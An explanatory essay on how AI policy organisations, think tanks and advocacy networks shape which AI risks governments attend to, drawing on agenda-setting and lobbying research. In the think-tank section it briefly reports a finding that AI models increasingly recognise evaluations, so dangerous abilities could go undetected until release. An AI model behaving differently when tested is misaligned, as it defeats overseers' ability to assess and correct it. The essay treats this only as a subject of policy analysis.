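# How AI policy organisations influence which AI risks governments pay attention to

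## What is agenda-setting, and who tells governments about AI risks?

Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues come to receive attention and others do not, before anyone decides what to do about them. It matters because ministers and legislators don't have time for every problem that might deserve their attention. On AI alone, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Many of the entries overlap, since people often use different words for the same worry. But even sorted into 24 groups, the list is longer than most politicians could keep in view alongside health, defence and the budget. It also keeps growing, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories.

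### The limit on attention

Politicians know that they miss most of the information that reaches them. In *Surviving Information Overload*, Walgrave and Dejaeghere (2016) interviewed fourteen of Belgium's most powerful politicians, seven party leaders and seven ministers, about how they choose what to take in. One minister said that credible sources exist for both sides of everything: "You find thesis and antithesis." Another said that his head was sometimes too full to take in a new book.

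Walgrave and Dejaeghere start from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people search only a small share of their options and stop when they find one that is good enough. They studied how this search works in practice. They found that ministers rely first on office procedures to keep raw information away from them, then apply rules of thumb to whatever gets through. Ministers live with the remaining uncertainty by trusting that they can correct a mistake later. One weakness in the evidence is that it consists of fourteen people's own accounts, which the interviewers took at face value. Walgrave and Dejaeghere accept that they can show that a method exists but not how common it is. The office procedures still pose a problem for anyone trying to warn a minister, because a report that an adviser discards never reaches the minister, however sound it is.

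Politicians also differ in which sources they consult. *Hierarchy position & personality predict politicians' choice of information sources* (Joly and Hofmans, 2023) studied 269 Belgian politicians and found that both rank and personality predicted their choices. An organisation that backbenchers read may therefore reach few ministers.

### Three agendas

Researchers distinguish three agendas. The media agenda is the set of issues that news outlets cover, ranked by how much space and prominence they get. The public agenda is the set of issues that ordinary people consider important, which pollsters usually measure by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. The policy agenda is the set of issues that officials and legislators are paying serious attention to at a given time, which researchers infer from evidence such as hearings, speeches and bills.

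The media, public and policy agendas are distinct. Policy scholars once took heavy news coverage as a sign of public concern, but research on public opinion has since given them reason to stop. Influence also runs in more than one direction. Journalists report on what parliament is debating, and officials learn of problems from each other and from specialists without involving journalists or voters. That private route matters a good deal for a technical subject like AI, where a well-placed briefing can put an issue before a committee while newspapers ignore it. Political scientists have several theories of how problems reach the policy agenda, but the field began with evidence about the media and the public.

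### The Chapel Hill study

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, cared about during the 1968 presidential campaign with what their news covered. It studied salience, which is how important an issue seems to an audience relative to other issues.

They drew names at random from the voter lists of five precincts and, between 18 September and 6 October, interviewed 100 people who had not yet definitely decided how to vote. They chose undecided voters because campaign information was most likely to affect them. The interviewers asked each person to name the two or three main things that the government should concentrate on, whatever the politicians were saying. Meanwhile, the researchers collected coverage from the nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political news: four newspapers from Durham and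 Raleigh, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. They sorted the news and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories and separated major news items, such as lead stories, from minor ones.

McCombs and Shaw found a correlation of +.967 between the emphasis of major news items and voters' own priorities, and +.979 for minor items. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1, and +1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly.

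These figures are very high, but two details make them less impressive. The paper's tables cover only five substantive issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and close agreement is much easier to get on five items than on fifty. The coefficients also compare all voters with all media, and the results for single outlets varied much more. The correlation was .94 for major items in the *Durham Morning Herald* but only .30 for those in *Time*.

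McCombs and Shaw tested one rival explanation, that voters mainly notice news about their own side. For the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate, they compared how closely the respondents' priorities matched all the news with how closely they matched the news about that candidate's party. All the news was the closer match in 18 of 24 comparisons.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlations did not prove that the news changed voters' priorities. They measured coverage and concern over the same few weeks, so we cannot tell from their data which changed first. Editors may have been printing what readers already cared about, or both may have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought these explanations implausible. They argued that few voters could observe the campaign except through the news, and that journalists' sense of what is newsworthy usually differs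 sharply from that of their audiences. They added that five of the nine news sources were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill, so the town's voters were very unlikely to have shaped the coverage they saw.

That last argument rules out fewer explanations than it seems to. National outlets could have been following national opinion, which Chapel Hill voters may well have shared. A family with a son in Vietnam knew the war mattered without watching CBS. The candidates' speeches could also have shaped both the coverage and the voters' answers.

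Ten years later, *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) reported that the many follow-up studies had mainly produced confusion, and that scholars still disagreed about the direction of cause and even about whether anyone had demonstrated media effects at all.

Experiments can at least partly settle which way the influence runs. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) arranged for news outlets to publish articles on chosen subjects on randomly selected dates. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 extra posts on the broad policy areas concerned. That increase equals about 62.7% of one day's volume, or roughly 9% a day when spread over the week. Such experiments are rare, for reasons King (2019) gives in slides on the same study: researchers can seldom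 randomise what the press prints, outlets compete for the same readers, and a single story may reach everybody, leaving no untouched group for comparison. The experiment shows that coverage can cause people to talk about an issue, but this effect on public talk need not carry over to the policy agenda.

### Salience and framing

The Chapel Hill study examined which issues voters thought about, while framing concerns how people understand those issues. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not do all four.

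Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows how strongly wording can affect people's choices. They told people that a disease would probably kill 600 and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. When Kahneman and Tversky instead said that 400 people would die under this option, support for it fell to 22%. The issue was equally prominent both times, and the options had the same outcomes.

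Similarly, suppose an employer's software ranks women's job applications below men's. A civil-rights group might present this as discrimination, blame the employer, and ask for enforcement of existing law. An engineering body might present it as unreliable software, blame poor testing, and ask for technical standards. Both would draw attention to AI in hiring, but a legislator who heard only the civil-rights group would see a different problem, and probably propose a different bill, from one who heard only the engineering body. Entman stresses that a frame works partly through what it leaves out. He notes that in the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented the options as war now or sanctions first with war likely later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

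Scholars disagree about how much salience and framing differ. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, distinguish whether we think about an issue from how we think about it, and trace the two effects to different mental processes. Repeated coverage makes an issue easier to recall, while framing convinces people that one idea is relevant to another, as when a news story leads readers to judge a tax by its effect on unemployment. McCombs instead regards framing as a refined form of agenda-setting, in which the media make certain aspects of an issue salient rather than the whole issue. On either view, a count of how often ministers mention "AI risk" measures the salience of a broad topic, and it could rise tenfold without anyone in government giving more attention to specific risks such as fraud or bioweapons.

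### Who does the telling

Much of what governments hear about AI risks comes from AI policy organisations. These are bodies outside government that try to inform or influence public decisions on AI through research, advice or advocacy.

- Safety-focused institutes work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley are examples.
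- General think tanks, such as RAND and the Brookings Institution, treat AI as one subject among many and often have decades of contacts with officials.
- Civil-rights and labour groups come to AI through the people they represent. In the United States they include the American Civil Liberties Union and the union federation AFL-CIO.
- Academic centres sit inside universities. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology writes largely for policymakers; Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI combines policy work with research and teaching.
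- Company policy teams speak for the firms that build the systems, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. They know things about their products that outsiders do not, and they have an obvious stake in the rules.

Professional bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery also offer advice on behalf of their members. Government institutes differ slightly because they belong to the state they advise. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both evaluate AI models and pass what they learn to other officials. An outside organisation that persuades one of these institutes has already got its concern inside government.

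All of these bodies play some version of the curator role. They select, interpret and package findings so that policymakers see a small part of what is known. They reach policymakers through the media or directly. Media access is how often news outlets quote, cite or publish an organisation or its experts. Direct access is contact with policymakers outside the media, through testimony at hearings, private meetings, briefings, seats on advisory committees and staff placed in government offices. An organisation can have a lot of one kind of access and little of the other. For example, a specialist who briefs a minister's staff every month may be unknown to the public.

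### The risks they might tell of

For a map of what there is to warn about, the most convenient source is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public guide to the repository that Slattery and colleagues describe. It sorts AI risks into seven domains:

- Discrimination and toxicity: unfair treatment, harmful content, and systems that work worse for some groups than for others.
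- Privacy and security: leaks of personal data, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
- Misinformation: false output that misleads people, and the loss of a shared picture of reality.
- Malicious actors: the use of AI for propaganda, surveillance, fraud, cyberattacks or weapons.
- Human-computer interaction: overreliance on AI, and the loss of human agency.
- Socioeconomic and environmental harm: concentrated power, inequality, worse jobs, races between developers, weak governance, and pollution.
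- AI system safety, failures and limitations: systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, acquire dangerous capabilities, fail in use, or defy explanation.

The domains reflect what people chose to include in earlier frameworks, so a domain with many entries is not necessarily more dangerous. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the map, works with governments and companies and wants them to adopt better risk management, so it too competes for officials' time.

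Policy debate mostly uses a cruder division between present harms and catastrophic risks. Present harms come from AI systems already in use, and include discrimination, surveillance, fraud and harm to workers. Catastrophic risks are possible harms on a very large scale, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control over AI systems, up to human extinction. A single one of the seven domains can include both. "Malicious actors", for example, covers voice-cloning scammers as well as groups seeking a biological weapon.

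The organisations that warn about AI risks emphasise different ones, and they differ widely in money, press coverage and contact with officials. If governments' attention follows access, they will consider a risk with well-connected advocates and overlook an equally serious one without them. But agreement between officials and organisations does not show that one influenced the other, a problem McCombs and Shaw also faced in Chapel Hill. Officials may seek out organisations that already share their concerns, or both may be reacting to the same new AI system. The question is whether unequal access changes which AI risks governments consider, or mostly reflects what governments were already willing to hear.

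## How does a problem get onto a government's agenda?

A problem can exist for decades before any government takes it up. Cobb and Elder (1971), in *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, gave pollution as an example, and complained that political scientists could not explain why an issue rooted in an old grievance can lie dormant and then suddenly become controversial. Several theories now try to explain this, but they differ on what holds problems back, and therefore on what an AI policy organisation can do.

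### Who gets in

Cobb and Elder blamed the gap on the democratic theory of their day. Research had shown that most citizens knew little about politics and took little part in it, and many theorists had concluded that democracy worked well enough as long as rival elites competed for votes. Cobb and Elder accepted this as a description but thought it led researchers to study who wins decisions and neglect who chooses the issues to be decided. They quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who guessed that Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time*, had a thousand or ten thousand times more control than Dahl himself over the alternatives debated at a national election.

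Early research on agendas borrowed the term "stable unrepresentation" from the sociologist William Gamson to describe a country in which large numbers of people remain outside the competition for political influence, while ordinary politics adds to the power of the groups already in it. Outsiders may have to break the rules of politics to get in at all. *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) argues that research on agendas has since lost touch with these questions about democracy and should return to them.

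In 1976 Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Howard Ross described three ways for an issue to reach the policy agenda. Groups outside government can publicise a grievance until officials have to respond. Leaders can raise an issue themselves and then seek public support. Or a group with good contacts can take an issue straight to officials and try to keep the public out of it.

On this account, an AI company or a well-connected institute could bring a risk to a ministry's attention without any change in public concern. Warehouse workers who object to tracking software would probably need a strike or a scandal to get the same attention. Press coverage would then be a poor guide to influence, because the organisations with the best contacts would need it least.

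### Keeping issues off the agenda

Some problems stay off the agenda because powerful people would rather not discuss them. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) criticised Dahl for studying power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got their way in the city's important decisions. Dahl concluded that the Citizens Action Commission was virtually powerless because it neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the same record could also mean the commission was so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike.

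*Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) describes a hidden kind of power called "nondecision-making", which limits decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. It differs from deciding not to act. A minister who rejects a proposal to license AI developers has made a decision, and people can criticise her for it. If her adviser never writes the proposal because he expects the developers to fight it, the government has made no decision for people to criticise.

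Bachrach and Baratz found an example of grievances going unraised in a study of a small American town it called Springdale. The school administrators had real grievances, but they knew that the town held rural values, that few of its leaders were professionals and that it traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. They kept quiet, so nobody had to turn them down. Bachrach and Baratz add that the people who benefit from such silence may not even know that they dominate, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

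Bachrach and Baratz concede that nobody can observe a nondecision, but say that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the obstacles in its way. Matthew Crenson tried something like this in *The Unpolitics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago regulated air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary's economy and hardly needed to lobby because people expected it to object. The comparison is suggestive, but other differences between the cities could also help explain the delay.

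If Bachrach and Baratz are right, AI risks are most likely to stay off the agenda when their remedies would hurt powerful companies or the state itself, as with police surveillance. Lists of bills and hearings won't show this, so a researcher would have to ask officials which proposals they had considered and dropped, and compare countries that have large AI industries with countries that have small ones.

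### Competition for attention

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even a very important one. He described a five-stage cycle. At first, few people notice the problem apart from those it hurts. Then the public discovers it with alarm, and with some euphoria about how quickly the country can fix it. Simonpoli (2023) gives the murder of George Floyd as an example of what triggers this stage. Enthusiasm cools once people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines as they become discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. Finally, the problem enters a long period of little attention, with occasional bursts of interest, and remains largely unsolved.

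Downs expected only some problems to follow this cycle. They hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit most people or a powerful few, and are not dramatic in themselves. Biased hiring software fits this description well. Human extinction would hurt everyone and is dramatic in itself, so it does not fit, though interest in it might still fade if years passed without an event to revive it.

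Downs based the pattern on his impression of the environmental debate and did not measure attention, but he noticed that agencies and programmes created during the excitement often outlive it. The US government has tended to create and reorganise agencies when public concern was at its peak or just afterwards. An organisation that wants lasting influence might therefore do better to use a period of public alarm about AI to get a new office or a reporting duty into law than to get more headlines.

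Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, argue that problems fade largely because other problems push them out. They treat public attention as a scarce resource and describe institutions such as newspapers, legislatures and courts as public arenas, each with a limited "carrying capacity", such as a newspaper's pages or a committee's hours. Problems compete for this space and need sustained drama to keep it. Success in one arena also helps in others. For example, press coverage of one committee's hearing can lead a second committee to hold its own.

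Hudson, in *Celebrity status*, quotes Geels and Penna's (2015) summary of the hierarchy of public problems. A few problems become celebrities. A larger number get some public attention, and professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them alive. Most remain on the margins. Global warming moved up this hierarchy in 1988, when an extraordinary summer of heat and drought in the United States drew attention to scientists whom the public had mostly ignored.

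If governments and the media could give only a fixed amount of attention to problems, AI policy organisations would have to compete with each other for it. A committee that spends its one free morning on loss of control can't spend it on benefit-fraud algorithms. But enough interest in AI may increase the attention available, by leading a parliament to create a new committee or a newspaper to hire an AI correspondent. Even then, Hilgartner and Bosk would expect vivid risks to get more attention than equally serious dull ones, and interest to fade as the novelty wears off.

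### Problems, policies and politics

John Kingdon interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transport, including officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent streams that run through government.

- In the problem stream, people try to persuade officials that a bad situation is something government should fix. Statistics help, as do complaints about existing programmes and focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw attention to a problem and to those who had warned of it.
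- In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- In the political stream, elections, shifts in the national mood and pressure from organised interests change what leaders are willing to do.

A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics changes, and it usually closes soon. Before it does, somebody has to attach a ready proposal to the problem and show leaders that the proposal suits them. Kingdon calls people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Often the three streams of problems, proposals and politics don't come together. Maricopa's *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a chapter of a college textbook, gives the example of US immigration, a prominent problem on which debate has become so partisan that no proposal is likely to win support from both parties.

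Suppose an institute in Washington wants Congress to address the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff could begin with the problem stream. Most members of Congress may have heard of the risk but regard it as remote. The institute could test whether novices plan dangerous laboratory work better with a chatbot than with a search engine, and repeat the test every six months so that congressional staff can see any trend. It can't produce a focusing event, but if the police arrest someone who used a chatbot to plan such work, its experts can speak to reporters within hours and explain why the story is about AI and not only about lax laboratory security.

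The institute also needs a proposal, and it could draft a bill requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their orders. Biosecurity specialists were suggesting such checks long before chatbots could discuss biology, and the US government published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010. Kingdon found that proposals tend to survive if specialists think they would work, if they fit the values of the people who must accept them, and if the government can afford them. So the institute would estimate the bill's cost, ask DNA suppliers what requirements they would accept, and spend a year or two taking drafts to committee offices until the idea became familiar, a process Kingdon calls "softening up".

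An AI policy organisation can do less about the political stream, because it cannot decide elections or the national mood. But its staff can find a sponsor in each party, learn which companies will object and why, and brief both parties' advisers before an election so that the winners already know them.

Once an AI policy institute has drafted a proposal, it waits for an opportunity to get it into law. That might be a foiled attack, a new administration, or the annual defence bill, which must pass and which members of Congress can amend. The institute may have only weeks to get its draft to the sponsors. If it has no draft ready, members will use whatever other proposal is available. The choice of proposal also affects which problem Congress thinks it has. For example, a DNA-screening bill puts the burden on biology suppliers, and AI developers might happily support it because it doesn't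 require them to do anything.

Kingdon also found that visible people, such as the president, leading members of Congress and the media, do most to determine which problems get attention. Researchers, career officials and congressional staff are less visible and mainly affect which policy options the government considers. If AI is similar, most AI policy organisations have more effect on what governments do about a risk than on whether they notice it.

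### Stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed American policy issues over several decades in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found long periods of calm broken by bursts of rapid change, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. During the calm, a small circle of officials, legislators and interested companies controls an issue, and the issue's favourable public image discourages outsiders from interfering. Changes are small because objections from inside the circle tend to counteract them.

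American nuclear power is one example of how a problem gets onto a government's agenda. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee controlled nuclear policy, and the public associated nuclear power with progress and cheap electricity. Critics then drew attention to safety, and each success made the next one easier. As coverage turned hostile, more congressional committees held hearings, and state regulators and courts became involved. The original group was already losing control of the policy before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

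Critics of nuclear power gained influence by moving the argument to other institutions with authority over the issue, where they had a better chance. Baumgartner and Jones call this venue shopping. Opponents of police facial recognition did the same when they took their case to city governments instead of waiting for Congress, and in 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using the technology.

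Baumgartner and Jones's account suggests that AI policy will go through years of minor adjustments while one ministry and its usual advisers control it, followed by a rush of activity when someone changes how the subject is seen and other institutions claim authority over part of it. An organisation's contacts can lose much of their value at that point. A think tank with close ties to the science ministry may lose influence if control passes to the defence ministry. New institutions also give outsiders a way in, so a group that nobody in the science ministry would meet may find a court or a regional parliament willing to listen.

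### When politicians follow the news

All these theories give journalists a role, but scholars disagree about how much influence journalists have. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of whether news coverage affects politicians' priorities outside election campaigns. Almost half of the studies found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. McCombs and Shaw's work on voters could not settle the question, because politicians have information and motives that voters lack.

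Walgrave and Van Aelst describe evidence that the media sometimes follow the political agenda. One study of three US safety laws found that *New York Times* coverage trailed the Senate's work on them. Kingdon drew a similar conclusion from his interviews, calling examples of media importance "fairly rare". He noted that journalists prefer the most spectacular stories, which often come at the end of the policy process, long after the agenda is settled. For example, a parliament's final vote on an AI bill makes a better story than the meeting where someone first suggested it.

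There is also evidence that media coverage sometimes leads policymakers to pay attention to a problem. A study of the years 1985 to 1992 concluded that coverage of global warming contributed considerably to the growth of policy attention. In a 1983 experiment, policymakers who watched television news came to see the issue it covered as more important and government action on it as more urgent.

Much of the disagreement about whether media coverage affects political agendas comes from what researchers counted as a response. Walgrave and Van Aelst distinguish symbolic agendas, such as speeches and press briefings, from substantial ones, such as laws and budgets. Every scholar who found a strong effect had measured a symbolic agenda. This is unsurprising for presidents' public remarks, because presidents make many of them for journalists. Researchers who looked at legislation and spending found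 much weaker effects, and one study found no link between coverage and later budgets. However, budgets change slowly, so a study that checks too soon could miss a real effect. On this evidence, a rise in ministerial speeches about AI risks after a month of alarming headlines is a weak sign that the government will act.

News has more influence on unobtrusive issues, which people would not otherwise notice. In Canada, for instance, Soroka (2002) found that the media set the political agenda on the environment in particular. News may also sway politicians more on new issues, where they have no settled position, and on issues that clearly belong to one institution. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect the most influence from negative stories that define a problem plainly and point to a solution. Influence should be greater still when many outlets keep covering the same issue in the same way, but this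 seldom happens outside a crisis.

For AI, some of these conditions favour media influence and others work against it. Loss of control over AI systems is a new issue that politicians don't encounter in daily life, so news coverage could matter a great deal. But responsibility for it is spread over several ministries, and careful reporting on it is heavily hedged. A story about a bank whose software refuses loans to black customers has victims, a culprit and a regulator. Coverage of catastrophic risks might therefore produce speeches and summits more easily than laws, while coverage of present harms might produce fewer speeches but more enforcement. This is a guess, and the conditions behind it were themselves partly guesses, since Walgrave and Van Aelst had no systematic comparison of issues to work with and borrowed several hypotheses from research on public opinion. *Mass Media Effects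 and the Political Agenda* counts more than thirty further studies between 2005 and 2015, with a wider range of countries and richer data.

### Where the theories conflict

A serious AI risk might be missing from the agenda because it lost a competition for space, as Hilgartner and Bosk's work suggests, or because powerful interests are keeping it out, as Bachrach and Baratz's does. If it lost a competition, it should do better when space appears, for example in a quiet month for news or after parliament sets up a committee on technology. If powerful interests are keeping it out, extra space won't help much, and the risk should appear more readily where those interests are weak. A researcher could check both explanations by following one risk, such as workplace surveillance, through several legislatures with different amounts of committee time and different local employers.

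Downs differs from Baumgartner and Jones mainly on how much lasting change a burst of attention produces, rather than on whether attention fades. Downs stressed that most of the problem remains, while Baumgartner and Jones argued that a burst of attention can rearrange the institutions in charge and so affect policy for decades. For an AI risk, the difference would be visible a few years after coverage had collapsed. Downs's cycle would leave a few surviving programmes and little progress on the problem. The lasting shift that Baumgartner and Jones describe would leave new agencies with growing budgets, new people involved in decisions, and fundamentally different rules.

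Statistical tests on AI policy rely heavily on timing to judge whether the media lead politicians or follow them, but timing can mislead. A minister who learns on Monday that a newspaper will expose a faulty algorithm on Wednesday may announce an inquiry on Tuesday. The inquiry then comes before the story that caused it. Interviews with the people involved would help, as would experiments like King and colleagues', in which researchers choose the publication dates.

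Kingdon thought specialists mainly influence which policy options governments consider, whereas Cobb, Ross and Ross thought well-placed groups could put an issue on the agenda without involving the public. This disagreement matters most for AI policy organisations. The best test would be risks that no leading politician or newspaper had yet raised. If officials began work on such a risk soon after an organisation briefed them, and officials elsewhere who had no briefing did not, Kingdon would have underrated specialists' influence on the agenda. If organisations' ideas appear only in the details of policies on risks that politicians had already taken up, his account would hold. Cases that test this are hard to find because a private briefing may leave no public trace.

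## How do think tanks choose which risks to pass on?

Outsiders rarely see how think tank staff choose which AI risks to brief people on, because think tanks don't publish lists of the briefs they decided not to write. People who work in think tanks regard this choice as an important part of the job. The Center for Global Development's *The “Triple Threat” Facing Think Tanks* describes a gathering in Barcelona where a trainer urged think tanks to concentrate on work that AI can't yet do for them, including "deciding what actually deserves attention".

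### From a research finding to a briefing

In the curator role, an analyst selects a research finding, judges whether it is credible, frames it as a policy problem, proposes a remedy, and then delivers the result to a chosen official.

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the public has the model. A think tank analyst with a month to write a paper will find this warning among hundreds of other findings, and is more likely to select it if her institute already works on testing. She may pass over an equally good study of errors in benefits software simply because none of her colleagues follows welfare policy.

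She then has to decide whether to believe the finding. She might ask whether the researchers used an artificial setting that any model would recognise, and whether anyone outside the company repeated the result. Most of the officials who read her brief will not have time to check the finding, so they will judge her organisation instead. That gives think tanks a reason to look impartial. Shaw, Russell and colleagues studied four British think tanks that tried to influence health policy, and found that all four publicly presented themselves as independent, partly by using the technocratic language of health planning. Shaw and colleagues doubt that this kind of expertise is as neutral as it looks.

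The analyst next restates the finding as a problem that a committee could address. "Models can recognise evaluations" means little to its members, so she might write that "the government relies on company tests that may miss the danger". A consumer group could present the same finding as a warning that products may behave worse in people's homes than in the laboratory. The remedy might be a legal right for outside testers to examine models, a duty to report incidents after release, or more money for research. Finally, the analyst might deliver her brief to an adviser whose minister is already drafting a law on testing.

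Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) did some of this translation in public. Their Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for technical research on AI safety, and they added a note that regroups the research by policy area. The note lists filtering a model's training data under biological security, child safety and the security of models that anyone can download. An organisation that brought this research to a government would have to decide which of the three problems to stress.

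Analysts don't always take the steps in this order. An organisation that has wanted a licensing law for years may start with the remedy and look for findings that support it. Its brief could still be accurate, but the official reading it can't tell what evidence the organisation would have chosen without a law in mind.

### Between universities, politics, business and the media

In *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs*, the sociologist Thomas Medvetz places think tanks in the gaps between more established institutions. They borrow from universities, government, business and the media without belonging fully to any of them. According to UC San Diego's *New book out by Professor Medvetz* (2012), his book *Think Tanks in America* treats this ambiguity as the source of their impact. A think-tank analyst can speak with something like a professor's authority and can also write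 a two-page memo within days.

Analysts in this position also have to please several audiences. Medvetz found that a successful policy expert must sell arguments to politicians, journalists and funders. Politicians want help with issues that are about to become prominent, so a good expert anticipates those issues months in advance. Journalists want something short and clear. Funders have their own priorities, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many experts dropped their earlier topics and proposed "terrorism studies".

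Crooked Timber's *Think Tank Sociology* (2008) quotes Medvetz as reporting that most of the policy experts he studied did not read the major academic journals in their fields. AI may be a partial exception, since much of the research appears first in company reports and free online papers. Even so, an analyst who learns of research mainly through colleagues and the news will tend to pass on risks that others have already noticed.

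If Medvetz is right, think tanks are most likely to pass on a risk that interests all of their audiences. AI-assisted cyberattacks meet this condition because they interest defence officials, make news and attract funding. A slow decline in the skills of doctors who rely on diagnostic software might interest a medical researcher but be of little use to a politician or a journalist.

Medvetz concludes that think tanks produce simplified and sometimes pseudo-scientific knowledge. In an interview for On Think Tanks' *The Think Tank Scholar*, he compared their experts to opposing witnesses in a trial, who cancel each other out. But he found no evidence that these experts are less able than academics, and following demand isn't always a mistake. Terrorism, for example, probably did deserve more study after 2001. His case is stronger on which topics get studied than on whether the research is wrong.

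### Why think tanks brief people who already agree

Researchers have found since the 1960s that American lobbyists mostly talk to legislators who already support them. If the purpose of a briefing were to change minds, a think tank should instead concentrate on undecided legislators. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists focus on their supporters.

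They reject two common theories as general explanations. The first, that lobbyists trade campaign money for votes, is hard to reconcile with the small sums involved. One careful study of American farm groups found that they won votes on a 1985 bill by raising their donations by only $180. The theory also doesn't explain why congressional offices welcome think tanks that have no donations to offer and no large membership to mobilise. The second theory is that lobbyists persuade legislators by telling them things they don't know. If so, lobbyists would focus on undecided legislators, but legislators deciding how to vote already have plenty of advice from colleagues, party leaders and constituents.

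Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators are mainly short of time. They care about many issues, but each takes work and they have few staff. Because lobbyists specialise, they can give a sympathetic legislator research, political intelligence (such as who will oppose an amendment) and labour (such as drafting it). This help lets the legislator do more on the issue without changing her mind.

Their model treats this help as a subsidy to a limited budget of effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator's office has 100 hours a month and spends 20 of them on AI. A think tank writes an AI speech that would have taken the office ten hours. If the staff divide the resulting 110 hours in the same proportions as before, AI gains only two hours of work, and the other eight go to issues the think tank doesn't care about.

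Suppose instead that the think tank offers an hour of its analysts' time for every hour the staff spend on an AI amendment. The office's usual 20 hours on AI would then yield 40 hours of work. Since each hour achieves more, the senator might move ten more staff hours from other issues, which would bring the total work on AI to 60 hours and leave 70 staff hours for everything else. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this second arrangement, which economists call a matching grant.

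The model predicts that lobbyists will help their keenest allies most, favour powerful ones such as committee leaders, and mostly leave opponents and undecided legislators alone. It fits the known facts well, but Hall and Deardorff built it to explain many of them, so the fit is not a strong test. A better test would be whether allies who receive help work harder on the issue than equally committed allies who don't.

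Under the model, when an AI risk is new and few legislators have a view on it, a think tank has few allies to help, and somebody has to persuade the first allies. Hall and Deardorff accept that persuasion sometimes happens, but they think the right conditions for it are uncommon. A think tank that wants quick results therefore has reason to choose a risk that already has a champion in the legislature, and risks without one get little more attention than before.

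### When central organisations decide for others

Small organisations often wait for larger ones to take up an issue. Charli Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, asked why campaigners condemn some weapons and ignore others that seem comparable. (She is not the Carpenter who wrote *Agenda Democracy*.) She found that much depends on whether the best-connected organisations in a network of campaigners adopt an issue, a decision she calls "agenda-vetting".

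Her best-known case is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. In a preview of her book on the blog Duck of Minerva, she writes that academics began calling for a ban in 2004 and that major humanitarian organisations virtually ignored them for over seven years. When she asked people in those organisations about the issue in 2009, one replied, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011, no campaigning organisation had formally put the weapons on its agenda.

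Then, in late 2011, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross acknowledged the ethical problems in a speech. Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban the following year. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and by mid-May 2013 it had 29 members. Carpenter adds in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that a UN conference then led to continuing talks between governments. The academics had been making their case all along, but other organisations took up the issue only after the central ones did.

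Carpenter thinks that central organisations consider an issue's merits, how it would affect their relations with other organisations, and how it connects to issues they already work on. This helps explain why autonomous weapons, which nobody had yet deployed, overtook depleted uranium munitions, which critics had long accused of harming people in war zones.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, think that Carpenter overstates the role of the big organisations. They compared six disarmament campaigns, using interviews, links between websites and the careers of individual campaigners. A small group of people kept returning to central positions even as they moved between employers. These professionals steered organisations towards issues that suited their own expertise. Organisations that had already campaigned together found it easy to do so again, so the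 same coalitions tended to re-form around new weapons. When campaigns began depended less on political opportunity than on when experienced staff became free and on who wanted to claim an issue first.

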